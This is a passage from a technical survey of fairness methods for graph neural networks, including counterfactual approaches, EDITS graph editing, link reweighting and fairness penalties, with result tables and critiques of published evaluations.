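| German credit | NIFTY | 72.1 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| German credit | CAF | 71.9 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Bail | NIFTY | 92.0 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Bail | CAF | 91.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Credit defaulter | NIFTY | 72.9 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Credit defaulter | CAF | 73.4 | 8.6 | 6.9 |

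The improvement in ΔSP is clearest on Bail. On German credit, NIFTY's ΔSP had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so the 1.1-point difference means little. CAF also had a lower ΔSP than GEAR on all three datasets, but the comparison on Credit is doubtful. The GEAR results for Credit are identical to those in GEAR's own paper, which used a version of the graph with 137,377 links, while CAF's paper lists 1,436,858 links.

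A real person from group 1 has realistic features but may not match Ana's counterfactual. Her closest match in that group may also earn 38 but have a U of −2, while Ana's is 8. Ana's true counterfactual has the same U as she does and earns 48. Kusner and colleagues also distinguish counterfactual comparisons from comparisons between different people who happen to have the same features.

Matching on the label causes another problem. Guo and colleagues motivate CAF with a woman who was rejected by a college and wonders what would have happened to a man with a similar background. But CAF matches her only with men who have the same label, meaning men the college also rejected, so these matches could not show whether the college had admitted similar men. CAF's causal model also assumes that the label is independent of the group, which is false whenever the groups have different base rates.

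The best evidence for CAF's matches comes from a synthetic graph of 2,000 people, for which Guo and colleagues could compute the true counterfactuals. The matches were closer to the true counterfactuals than the copies made by NIFTY or GEAR. CAF's δCF was 7.1%, compared with 10.4% without the matching loss and 11.8% for GraphSAGE. But Guo and colleagues built the graph from CAF's causal model, so the test could not reveal errors in that model.

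### When the causal model is a guess

Two causal models can fit the same data perfectly and still differ on every counterfactual. Suppose a yes/no feature x is equally likely to be yes or no in both groups. In one model, x equals a coin flip U for everyone. In the other, x equals U in group 0 and the opposite of U in group 1. A predictor that outputs x has a ΔSP of 0 in both models. Changing someone's group never affects the prediction in the first model but always reverses the prediction in the second. Even an experiment that assigned groups at random could not distinguish the two models, because half of each group would have x = yes in either case.

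Kusner and colleagues accept this limitation. They describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures that researchers should revise when new data contradict them. If several models are plausible, researchers can train a predictor to be approximately fair under all of them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) provides tools to estimate how much unfairness an unmeasured common cause could hide. These approaches make the uncertainty explicit, but someone must still decide which models are plausible and how strong the effect of a hidden cause could be.

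*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that a method also needs to search a family of models that includes the right one. GEAR's family could exclude the right model for the Bail data, which cover only defendants whom courts released. If judges released Black defendants only when they had especially strong cases, background variables and race would be related in the data, even if they were unrelated among all defendants. GEAR's adversary would then remove a real difference between the groups' background variables.

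Better generators address only part of the problem, as the two methods below still require someone to choose a causal model. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) improves the generated counterfactuals but acknowledges that, because of estimation errors, they are not guaranteed to agree with the assumed causal graph. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) applies a causal model to link formation, so that a graph generator learns from links with the sensitive attribute's influence removed.

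*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this step by training a network to answer counterfactual questions directly from observational data. The network's mean squared error was 1.6 to 7 times lower than that of methods given the true causal graph. However, it was trained on pairs of actual and counterfactual outcomes from the same causal model as the test data, and no such pairs exist for bail defendants or borrowers.

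### Whether group membership can be switched

Some philosophers and social scientists object to asking what a person would have been like had their race been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that nobody can answer this without first saying what race is. One can imagine changing race alone if it is a biological trait such as skin colour, but this view is scientifically outdated. If race is a product of history and power, it is unclear what would remain the same about a person after the change.

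*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that causal diagrams also misrepresent sex, because social relations and meanings partly constitute the group. Having a spouse, for example, is part of being married, not an effect of it. If certain expectations and treatment are likewise part of being a woman in a particular society, a model cannot change a person's sex and count these as separate effects.

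Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" can be shorthand for many more specific changes, which may each be possible even if making them all at once is not. For instance, researchers have randomized the names on job applications to change the race that employers perceive. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either, so researchers must still say which conception they are using. They list questions that designers should answer first, including whom the designers consulted about the category and what they mean by similar people.

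The reply is convincing for job applications, where the experiment changes only a name and measures the employer's response. It gives less support to GEAR, which has to estimate how a person's income and friendships would have differed if their sensitive attribute had been different. NIFTY's flip largely avoids the objection because it changes only an input to a program, but for the same reason it reveals less about discrimination. The strength of the objection also depends on the attribute. People can move between regions, so a counterfactual about a Pokec user's region is easier to understand than one about a defendant's race.

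The question about similarity applies directly to CAF, even though it does not construct a changed version of a person. CAF measures similarity by the distance between vectors that the network learns, so nobody explicitly decides which differences between a man and a woman should count.

### Swapped neighbours and necessary representations

More recent methods use counterfactual ideas without trying to reconstruct how a person's life would have differed. Fair-ICD, introduced by Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, changes only the neighbours. It replaces each neighbour from a person's own group with the person from the other group whose features are most similar to that neighbour's. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of neighbours in the other region from 0.7 to 8.1, out of 16.5.

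Some people have no good replacement, so an MLP learns to predict the average features of the new neighbourhood from a person's own features. Fair-ICD adds this prediction to the original features, runs a GNN on the original graph and trains it against an adversary that predicts the region. With a GCN on Pokec-n, Fair-ICD had a ΔSP of 0.7 points and an accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 1.2 points and 67.2% for NIFTY and 3.8 points and 68.6% for the plain GCN. NIFTY's ΔSP was 3.8 points with both GIN and GraphSAGE, while Fair-ICD's was 1.4 with GIN and 1.2 with GraphSAGE.

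These results come from one dataset and do not show how much the swaps contribute. A separate comparison of swapping neighbours, dropping edges and masking features does not isolate the effect of swapping either, because the accuracy and ΔSP it lists for swapping are those of the full method, which includes the adversary. The swaps also do not estimate which friends a user would have had in the other region. They make each neighbourhood more mixed, which may reduce ΔSP even if the new neighbours are unrealistic.

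Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, change the representation instead of the sensitive attribute. The probability in the title is the chance that a person would have label y with representation c but not with a different representation c̄. Under two assumptions, it equals

P(y | c) − P(y | c̄)

If 90% of people with representation c repay a loan and 20% of people with representation c̄ do, the probability that c is both necessary and sufficient for repayment is 0.7. This calculation assumes that no common cause affects both the representation and the label, and that changing c̄ to c never turns someone who would repay into someone who would not. The first assumption fails if group membership affects the features and also biases the labels directly.

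FairSNR trains a second network to change each representation c into a version c̄ that is at least a set distance away but gives the same prediction. The encoder and classifier learn to make a correct prediction from c and a different prediction from c̄. In one place, the paper instead describes training as minimizing the difference between the two predictions, which would have the opposite effect. These steps don't use the sensitive attribute, so FairSNR also uses an adversary to remove group information, as FairGNN does.

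The table compares FairSNR with NIFTY, both using a GCN, in per cent.

| Dataset | AUC, NIFTY | AUC, FairSNR | ΔSP, NIFTY | ΔSP, FairSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 68.8 | 66.2 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Credit defaulter | 72.0 | 68.3 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-z | 71.6 | 76.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Pokec-n | 69.2 | 77.3 | 7.0 | 1.1 |

FairSNR's results are strongest on Pokec, because it also had a higher AUC than the plain GCN there. In the full German credit dataset, 70% of clients are good risks. If the same is true of the test set, a model that labelled everyone a good risk would get an F1 of 82.4, the same as FairSNR. Such a model has a ΔSP of 0, so FairSNR's gap may be small there because its predictions vary little.

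Liu and colleagues also removed each part of FairSNR in turn. The version without the adversary was generally fairer than the version without the necessity and sufficiency constraints, although only the adversary uses the sensitive attribute. According to them, this is because the constraints discard features that only correlate with the label. They measured fairness only by ΔSP and ΔEO, so their experiments do not test whether the prediction for a person would change if that person belonged to a different group.

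## EDITS: changing features and edges before training

EDITS changes the data once, and any GNN can then train on the result. FairGNN and NIFTY change how a network learns, so a developer who switches from a GCN to GraphSAGE has to train and tune the debiasing again. EDITS does not use labels or a network's predictions, and Dong and colleagues chose its settings using only two measures of bias in the data.

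### Measuring bias in features and links

Attribute bias is the average distance between the two groups' distributions, taken one feature at a time:

b_attr = (1/M) Σ W(X_m⁰, X_m¹)

M is the number of features, and X_m⁰ and X_m¹ are the normalized values of feature m in groups 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other.

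Suppose the values are {1, 2, 3} in one group and {2, 3, 4} in the other. Moving 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 shifts each value by 1, so the average shift is 1. Moving 1 to 4 and leaving 2 and 3 in place gives the same average, (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. No other way of moving the values gives a smaller average, so the distance is 1. The distance also reflects differences in spread. The groups {1, 2, 3} and {2, 2, 2} have the same mean, but the distance between them is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

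Structural bias is the same distance, measured after the features have spread along the links:

P = αA_norm + (1 − α)I

R = (β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H) X_norm

b_stru = (1/M) Σ W(R_m⁰, R_m¹)

X_norm is the normalized feature matrix. A_norm is the adjacency matrix with each link divided by the square root of the product of the two people's link counts. The identity matrix I keeps part of each person's own value. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.5. P covers direct neighbours, P² also reaches neighbours of neighbours, and the weights β usually decrease with distance.

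Dong and colleagues prove that this spreading acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps the part of a feature that varies smoothly along links and weakens the part that differs sharply between neighbours. With α at 0.5, one round multiplies each component of a feature by 1 − λ/2, where λ runs from 0 for the smoothest component to 2 for the sharpest. A component with λ = 1 is half as large after one round and a quarter as large after two. In a homophilous graph, group membership is fairly smooth, so spreading largely preserves a feature that follows it.

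Structural bias depends on the features as well as the links. If two groups have no links between them but their features have the same distribution before and after spreading, b_stru is 0, even though a model that also used embeddings from random walks could easily separate the groups.

The Wasserstein distance also does not measure how much the groups overlap. In the earlier six-person graph, averaging over neighbours lowers the distance from (1 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2 to about 1.7, but a single cut-off can separate the groups only after averaging. ΔSP can therefore be much larger even when the Wasserstein distance is lower.

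### The alternating optimization

EDITS tries to reduce both kinds of bias together. For each feature, it lists a person's own value and the values after 1, 2, …, H rounds of spreading. It then reduces the distance between the two groups' distributions of these lists.

Computing that distance directly would mean searching over every way of moving one distribution onto the other. EDITS instead uses an equivalent form, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

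W = max over f of (average of f in one group − average of f in the other)

The maximum is taken over every function f whose slope is never steeper than 1. For {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, the function f(x) = x gives averages of 3 and 2, so the difference is 1, the same as the distance found by hand. If f could be k times as steep, the maximum would be k times the distance.

A small neural network f_m learns this function for each feature m. The sum of the resulting differences is L₁, which the networks raise and the changes to the data lower, so training is a two-player game like FairGNN's. Each epoch has three steps:

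1. Distance approximators: update each f_m to increase L₁, then clip its weights to the range from −c to c. This keeps the function from becoming arbitrarily steep.
2. Features: multiply each column of X by a weight θ_m to get X̃, and update the weights to reduce L₁ + μ₁‖X̃ − X‖² + μ₂Σ|θ_m|. Clip each weight to between 0 and 1.
3. Links: treat every entry of the adjacency matrix as an adjustable number, and update the new matrix Ã to reduce L₁ + μ₃‖Ã − A‖² + μ₄Σ|Ã_ij|. Clip the entries in a similar way, then average Ã with its transpose so that each link has the same weight in both directions.

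The squared terms keep the new data close to the original, and the last terms favour small weights and few links. Dong and colleagues ran 100 epochs on Recidivism and 500 on the other graphs.

Dong and colleagues describe each f_m as a "single-layered" network. If that means a single linear layer, the network can detect only differences between the groups' averages. The estimated distance between {1, 2, 3} and {2, 2, 2} would then be 0, although the true distance is 2/3.

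With f_m linear and fixed, a short calculation shows which features lose weight. Feature m contributes θd to L₁, where d is its contribution at full weight. If S is the sum of the squared values in its column, the cost to minimize is θd + μ₁(1 − θ)²S + μ₂θ, and setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = 1 − (d + μ₂) / (2μ₁S)

For example, if μ₁S is 1 and μ₂ is negligible, a feature with d = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with d = 1.6 gets a weight of 0.2. The weight does not depend on whether the feature helps to predict the label.

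After the last epoch, EDITS sets the z smallest feature weights to 0, which deletes those features. It also turns Ã back into ordinary links by comparing it with A:

- An unlinked pair gets a link if its weight is greater than r times the largest increase in the matrix.
- A linked pair loses its link if its weight fell by more than r times the largest decrease.

All other pairs stay as they were. Suppose r is 0.5, the largest increase is 0.04 and the largest decrease is 0.6. EDITS then links every unlinked pair with a weight above 0.02 and deletes every link that lost more than 0.3. A pair with an optimized weight of 0.03 would therefore get a full link. Because the thresholds are relative, the largest change always exceeds its threshold if r is below 1, however small the change. The final graph can therefore differ considerably from the one that minimized the objective.

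### Why matched features can still reveal the group

In their appendix, Dong and colleagues state that if the distance is zero for every feature, there is "no clue to distinguish between the two groups". The earlier example of two features that reveal the group only together shows that this is false. Let both features take the values 1 and −1:

| Group | Half of the group | Other half | Product of the features |
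|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |

In both groups, each feature is 1 for half the people and −1 for the rest, so b_attr is 0. But turning one group's pairs of feature values into the other's requires changing one feature by 2 for every person, so the distance between the joint distributions is 2.

The structural measure can miss this too. If each person's only link is to someone with the same pair of values, spreading leaves the pattern of values unchanged, and b_stru is also 0. L₁ is then already at its minimum, so minimizing it doesn't require changing the data. A GNN with two hidden units can still compute |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for everyone in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1. EDITS would hide the group only if its masking step happened to delete one of the two features.

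EDITS can delete information only by masking features or changing links. Multiplying a feature by a positive number does not delete information, because a network can multiply its own weight for that feature by the inverse. If EDITS reduces past arrests to a tenth of their original scale, a first-layer weight ten times as large restores their full effect. In matrix form, if every feature weight is positive, X̃(Θ⁻¹W) = XW, where X is the original feature matrix, Θ is the diagonal matrix of feature weights, X̃ = XΘ is the reweighted feature matrix, and W is the network's first weight matrix.

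Small feature weights may still matter because training is limited. Dong and colleagues trained their GNNs for 1,000 epochs with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, so each GNN weight can move by roughly 1 during training. For a feature scaled to a tenth, that changes its effect by only about 0.1 in the original units, though later layers can compensate for some of the difference. Standardizing the rescaled columns before training, a common step, would cancel the feature weights entirely.

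### Bias and predictions before and after

The table shows the two bias measures (in thousandths) and the results (in per cent) of a GCN trained on the original data and on the edited data. UCSD34 is a graph of Facebook friendships at the University of California San Diego, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a student's major as the label.

| Dataset | Attribute bias | Structural bias | ΔSP | AUC |
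|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.43 → 0.33 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 5.70 → 2.74 | 67.83 → 67.38 |
| Pokec-n | 0.54 → 0.42 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 3.36 → 0.91 | 63.24 → 61.82 |
| UCSD34 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 1.27 → 0.27 | 63.33 → 62.43 |
| Credit defaulter | 2.46 → 0.56 | 4.45 → 2.36 | 12.93 → 9.13 | 73.62 → 70.16 |
| Recidivism | 0.95 → 0.39 | 1.10 → 0.52 | 7.89 → 5.39 | 86.91 → 85.96 |

On Recidivism, ΔSP fell by 2.5 points, far more than the variation between runs, and AUC fell by about 1 point. Across six datasets and three backbones (GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN), EDITS lowered average ΔSP in all 18 combinations and lowered AUC in 13, by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that one edited graph can help several kinds of GNN.

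Dong and colleagues also argue that their measures of data bias are valid because they fall along with ΔSP. The measures do fall whenever ΔSP falls, but they predict poorly how much it falls. On the three social networks, structural bias fell by only 7% to 14%, while ΔSP fell by 52% to 79%. On Credit defaulter and Recidivism, structural bias fell by about half, while ΔSP fell by only about 30%.

Sample logs that Dong and colleagues published with their code show the same loose connection between attribute bias and ΔSP. In the Credit defaulter run, average attribute bias fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 thousandths, much less than in the paper. Yet ΔSP fell from 13.3 to 10.1 points, nearly as much as in the paper, and AUC fell by only 0.4 points. The totals and averages in the logs imply that EDITS deleted four features from each of two datasets, leaving 9 of 13 in Credit defaulter and 14 of 18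 in Recidivism.

Dong and colleagues ran EDITS with only feature changes and with only link changes. They used German credit, Credit defaulter and their two synthetic graphs, one with biased features and the other with biased links. Each kind of change alone reduced ΔSP and roughly preserved AUC, but link changes reduced ΔSP more on all four graphs.

This is surprising for the graph whose links are random and whose bias is entirely in two features, because deleting those features would remove the source of the gap. The reason may be that added links average each person's biased values over more neighbours from both groups, which dilutes the group difference. On German credit, changing both features and links worked much better than changing either alone. ΔSP was about 35 points when a large μ₁ held the feature weights near 1, 34 when a large μ₃ held the links near their original values, and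 4 when both were free to change.

The method also extends to more than two groups by summing the squared differences between every pair of groups. On a synthetic graph with three groups, the extension roughly halved attribute bias between the two most different groups, from 0.0265 to 0.0134, while AUC stayed at 67.

Later comparisons found weaker effects. In *FairSIN*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested EDITS on Recidivism. A GCN's ΔSP fell only from 6.85 to 6.64, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 84.5%. With GraphSAGE, average ΔSP rose from 1.1 to 3.7, though it varied widely between runs. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that ΔSP on Credit defaulter fell from 14.6 to 11.5, which is closer to the original result but smaller than the variation between runs.

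*FairSample* (2024) attributes the weak results of EDITS and two other preprocessing methods to learning embeddings without labels. EDITS does not learn embeddings, but the point about labels still applies, because without them it cannot identify which features are useful.

An edited graph may also work for one task but not another. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) tested EDITS on link prediction with Polblogs, a network of political blogs. EDITS had a parity gap of 0.06, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary GCN, but its AUC was 0.66 instead of 0.89. EDITS adds and deletes links, which makes the original links harder to predict.

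### A weight for every pair of people

EDITS may add a link between any two people, so Ã needs an adjustable weight for every pair. The full Pokec-z graph has 67,797 users, so Ã has 67,797² entries, or about 4.6 billion. At four bytes each, they take 18.4 GB. Gradient descent needs a second matrix of the same size for the gradient, bringing the total to about 37 GB before counting the original matrix or any intermediate results. Storing only the 882,765 real links would take about 35 MB.

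This explains why the original paper and later studies seem to contradict each other. Dong and colleagues report results for Pokec-z and Pokec-n, but EDITS ran out of memory on both graphs when Yang and colleagues tested it on a 22 GB graphics card and when Ye and colleagues used a 24 GB card. It also ran out of memory on both in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024).

The EDITS paper used much smaller versions of the Pokec graphs, which leave out people with incomplete profiles. This reduces Pokec-z to 7,659 people, and a matrix for them takes about 0.23 GB. The largest graph in the paper, Credit defaulter, has 30,000 people and needs 3.6 GB per matrix. The published Pokec results therefore do not show that EDITS can run on the full graphs.

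### Cheaper ways to change the links

A method needs much less memory if it changes only existing links. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) drops links at random in every training epoch, but drops a larger share of those within groups. It keeps a link between groups with probability ½ + δ and a link within a group with probability ½ − δ. Spinelli and colleagues set δ to 0.25, so about three quarters of the links between groups and one quarter of the links within groups remain in each epoch.

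In Pokec-z, this lowers the share of links between users from the same region from 95% to about 87%. Yang and colleagues count an average of 19.2 neighbours per user, 0.9 of them from the other region. Setting δ to 0.5 would remove every same-region link, but the 63% of users with no link to the other region would then have no neighbours.

Spinelli and colleagues tested FairDrop on link prediction and node embeddings, not node classification. On Cora, a citation network, the sensitive attribute was an article's category. FairDrop reduced a GCN's gap between predicted links within and across categories only from 53.5 to 52.9 points, though accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.4%. One version of FairAdj, which learns a new adjacency matrix, reduced the gap to 32.3 points, but its accuracy was only 71.8% and training took 41 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for FairDrop.

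For node classification on Pokec-z, *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) reports a ΔSP of 1.9 points for FairDrop and 6.3 for FairGNN, with similar accuracy (67.8% and 68.3%). FairDrop trained in 0.7 seconds and FairGNN in 10.2. These results do not show that FairDrop is fairer, because both ΔSP values varied by more than 3 points between runs and FairGNN had the lower ΔEO (0.6 compared with 3.3).

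Yang and colleagues object that dropping links also discards useful information. Their simplest alternative, FairSIN-G, keeps every link and gives links between groups a weight of 1 + δ. This has little effect when such links are rare. On Pokec-n, doubling the weight of links between regions raises their share of the total weight only from 4% to 8%, and has no direct effect on the 69% of users who have no neighbours in the other region.

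FairSIN-F therefore changes the features instead. It trains an MLP on people who have neighbours in the other group to predict those neighbours' average features, then adds δ times the prediction to each person's features. Suppose a feature is 1 for everyone in one group and −1 for everyone in the other, and δ is 0.5. The new values are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the gap is half as large. As with EDITS, this only rescales the feature, which a network can undo. If δ were exactly 1, both values would become 0 and the feature would no longer distinguish the groups.

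The full FairSIN method repeats this correction in every layer and adds an adversary. The table gives ΔSP with a GCN, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Plain GCN | FairSIN-G | FairSIN-F | Full FairSIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 6.85 | 6.57 | 5.54 | 4.56 |
| Pokec-n | 3.75 | 2.56 | 1.16 | 0.57 |
| Pokec-z | 3.95 | 3.53 | 2.53 | 1.49 |

Like EDITS, FairSIN-F can run before training. Its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the plain GCN's on all three graphs. Its advantage over FairSIN-G supports the idea that reweighting existing links is not enough when few links connect the groups.

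FairSIN's results on Credit defaulter are much less convincing. Ye and colleagues measured a ΔSP of only 0.5 points but a false positive rate of 99.8%. The model gave almost everyone the positive label, which is correct for 78% of people, so its accuracy still looked normal. EDITS had a false positive rate of 43%, compared with 46% for a plain GCN.

Ye and colleagues propose FairGSE, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each existing link to raise the graph's structural entropy. This entropy is higher when people have similar numbers of links and more links join the two groups. On Credit defaulter, FairGSE reduced ΔSP from 14.6 to 5.1 points, with a false positive rate of 41%. The paper's theorem limits ΔSP to √(2 × shortfall), where the shortfall is the difference in bits between the maximum entropy and the actual entropy. A shortfall of half a bit allows a ΔSP of 1, the largest possible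 value, so the guarantee is useful only when the entropy is very close to its maximum.

Reweighting cannot create links that discrimination may have prevented, such as friendships between people in segregated neighbourhoods. *FairEdit* (Loveland, Pan and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds links as well as deleting them during training. The paper's brute-force version tries every possible single edit and keeps the one that most improves the flip rate. The FairEdit algorithm avoids this search by copying the graph, then randomly adding links between groups and deleting links within them. It compares the model's outputs on the two graphs and uses gradients to choose the altered link that most affects the difference.

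The gradient's size measures how strongly a link affects the outputs, but FairEdit ignores its sign, so the edit it chooses may not make the predictions fairer. With a GCN, ΔSP fell from 9.9 to 7.8 points on Recidivism and from 13.7 to 12.2 on Credit defaulter, but rose from 40.6 to 44.8 on German credit.

Loveland and colleagues recommend ten edits in total. That seems too few to explain the improvement on Recidivism, a graph with 321,308 links, where F1 also rose by 4 points. Differences between training runs may be responsible. The brute-force results for the GCN on that graph are also almost identical to those for GraphSAGE, which suggests a copying error. FairEdit is faster than brute force but can still need memory for every pair of people, and it too ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*.

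SF-GNN, the method in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, targets only some of the links within groups. It marks a link as prone to bias if the two people belong to the same group and at least one of these conditions holds:

- One of them is a hub, meaning that their number of links is at or above a chosen quantile.
- They have a neighbour in common.

SF-GNN marks links once, before training, and doesn't need a matrix of all node pairs. In each layer, it drops a marked link with a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 and otherwise multiplies the link's weight by 0.7 to 0.9. The loss also penalizes the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

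The rule probably marks nearly every link within a group. The experiments set the quantile between 0.4 and 0.6, so roughly half of all people count as hubs. Hubs also have most of the links, and a link is marked if even one of its ends is a hub.

The paper attributes SF-GNN's improvements to targeted filtering and to how training introduces the penalty, but its tests provide little evidence that the targeting helps. They compare the full method with versions that omit the penalty, omit the filtering, or filter the same number of links at random. Income is a graph of people from US census data, with race as the sensitive attribute. The values are ΔSP in percentage points.

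| Dataset | Full SF-GNN | No penalty | No filtering | Random filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.29 | 6.54 | 9.20 | 7.43 |
| German credit | 3.12 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Credit defaulter | 1.48 | 8.91 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Income | 3.38 | 21.84 | 2.88 | 3.25 |
| Pokec-n | 1.11 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.06 |

Random filtering gave a slightly lower ΔSP than targeted filtering on every graph except NBA, the smallest. On German credit, Credit defaulter and Income, the method gave a lower ΔSP without filtering than with it. Removing the penalty raised ΔSP about sixfold on Credit defaulter and Income, so the improvement on those two graphs came mainly from the loss function.

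## Fairness penalties in the training loss

Another way to debias a network is to add a measure of unfairness to the loss it already minimizes:

L = L_C + λ × L_fair

Regularization adds a penalty L_fair, weighted by λ, to the classification loss L_C. L_fair grows as the network treats the groups more differently, and λ controls how much accuracy is traded for a lower L_fair. FairGNN's covariance term, NIFTY's similarity loss and SF-GNN's parity term are all such penalties.

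A penalty with a fixed formula needs no second model, so the network can be trained by ordinary minimization, without an adversary. But unlike EDITS, it doesn't produce a cleaned graph that other people can reuse. It affects only the weights of one network trained to predict one label, so a new task, such as predicting fraud instead of default, requires training with the penalty again.

### What the covariance penalty measures

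Let p be the share of people in group 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the two groups' mean scores. Since s is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, the average of s × ŷ over everyone is p m₁. The overall mean score is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, so

Cov(s, ŷ) = p m₁ − p[p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The covariance is therefore the gap between the mean scores, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the group sizes. The factor is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.09 if one group has a tenth of the people. With the unequal groups, the penalty for the same gap is only about a third as large, so a penalty weight that works on one dataset may be too small on another.

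Equal means do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0.2. Both means are 0.55, so the covariance is zero, but ΔSP depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 reverses which group has the advantage. Strict parity requires the scores to be independent of the group. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) argues that neither a zero gap in mean scores nor a zero gap at one cut-off guarantees this.

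The gap in approval rates can be almost as large as possible even when the two groups' mean scores are equal. If everyone in group A scores 0.51, while 2% of group B score 1 and the rest score exactly 0.5, both means are 0.51. A rule that approves scores above 0.5 then accepts all of A and 2% of B. The penalty can also act on a gap in scores that has no effect on decisions. If everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.6, the same rule approves them all, but the penalty still pushes the scores together.

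The problem is worse if the penalty uses raw scores with no upper limit. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes this common shortcut, called the linear relaxation, which replaces the yes/no decision with the score. Suppose a classifier approves anyone with a positive score, and all ten people in group A score 1. In group B, nine people score −1 and one scores 19. Both groups have a mean score of 1, so the penalty is zero, but the classifier approves everyone in A and only one person in B. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces the failure of covariance penalties to such extreme scores. FairGNN limits their influence by using probabilities.

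An obvious fix is to match the spread of the scores as well as their mean. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) added such a constraint to a linear classifier, but the simplified version that its solver could handle did not consistently change fairness or accuracy.

### Penalties for parity and equal opportunity

Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information*, proposed a pair of penalties called EOSP for data in which only the labelled people have a known group:

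L = L_C + α L_EO + β L_SP

L_SP is the absolute gap between the two groups' mean predicted probabilities among labelled people. L_EO is the same gap among labelled people whose true label is positive. The penalties use probabilities instead of yes/no decisions because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the decisions provide no useful gradient.

L_SP is the covariance penalty without the factor p(1 − p), so it also misses differences between the groups when their means are equal. Neither penalty measures false positive rates separately, so both can be zero for a classifier like classifier C in the mortgage example, which wrongly approved far more people in one group than in the other.

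FairGNN estimates the missing groups so that its penalty covers everyone, while EOSP uses only the labelled people. EOSP therefore avoids estimation errors, but its sample can be very small. NBA has 100 labelled players, about 27 of them from overseas. L_EO compares only those with a positive label, so it may include only about a dozen overseas players. A network can also fit 100 labels almost perfectly. All labelled people with a positive label then have scores near 1, so L_EO is close to zero regardless of the network's predictions for everyone else.

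Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues added EOSP to seven methods and tested them on five datasets. The table shows results for two of these methods without and with EOSP, as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Labelled people | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairGNN | AUC, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 100 | 5.58 → 1.98 | 10.04 → 6.90 | 63.29 → 63.21 |
| Bail | 100 | 7.18 → 6.89 | 6.89 → 6.86 | 93.94 → 94.67 |
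| Credit defaulter | 6,000 | 9.61 → 1.54 | 11.13 → 1.20 | 69.16 → 69.03 |
| NBA | 100 | 7.22 → 8.47 | 7.74 → 6.97 | 74.36 → 74.19 |
| Pokec-n | 500 | 1.85 → 1.45 | 4.18 → 2.90 | 69.21 → 70.26 |

ΔSP fell in 31 of the 35 combinations, but the only large and consistent improvement was on Credit defaulter, where the average drop was 5.3 points. That dataset has at least 12 times as many labelled people as any other, which may explain why the penalty's effect carried over to its test set. On Bail, the average drop was 1.6 points, and about two thirds of it came from one unstable method. The other six methods improved by 0.6 points on average.

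The Credit result is convincing because balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative labels, stayed at 64% with the GCN. A network that gave everyone the same label would score 50%. However, the comparison somewhat favours EOSP because its weights were tuned for each dataset on validation data, with ΔSP and ΔEO as part of the score, while the other methods kept their published settings. This tuning also requires knowing the group of every validation user, about 16,600 people on Pokec-n, although training uses the groups of only 500.

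The clearest failure was GraphSAGE on German credit, where adding EOSP raised ΔSP from 7.0 to 11.6. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues attribute this to the short search for weights, but a longer search lowered ΔSP only to 8.4. The network without EOSP may be a misleading baseline. Its F1 averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 23, so in some runs it probably labelled very few clients good risks, which can produce a small ΔSP even without a fairness penalty.

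### Aligning whole distributions

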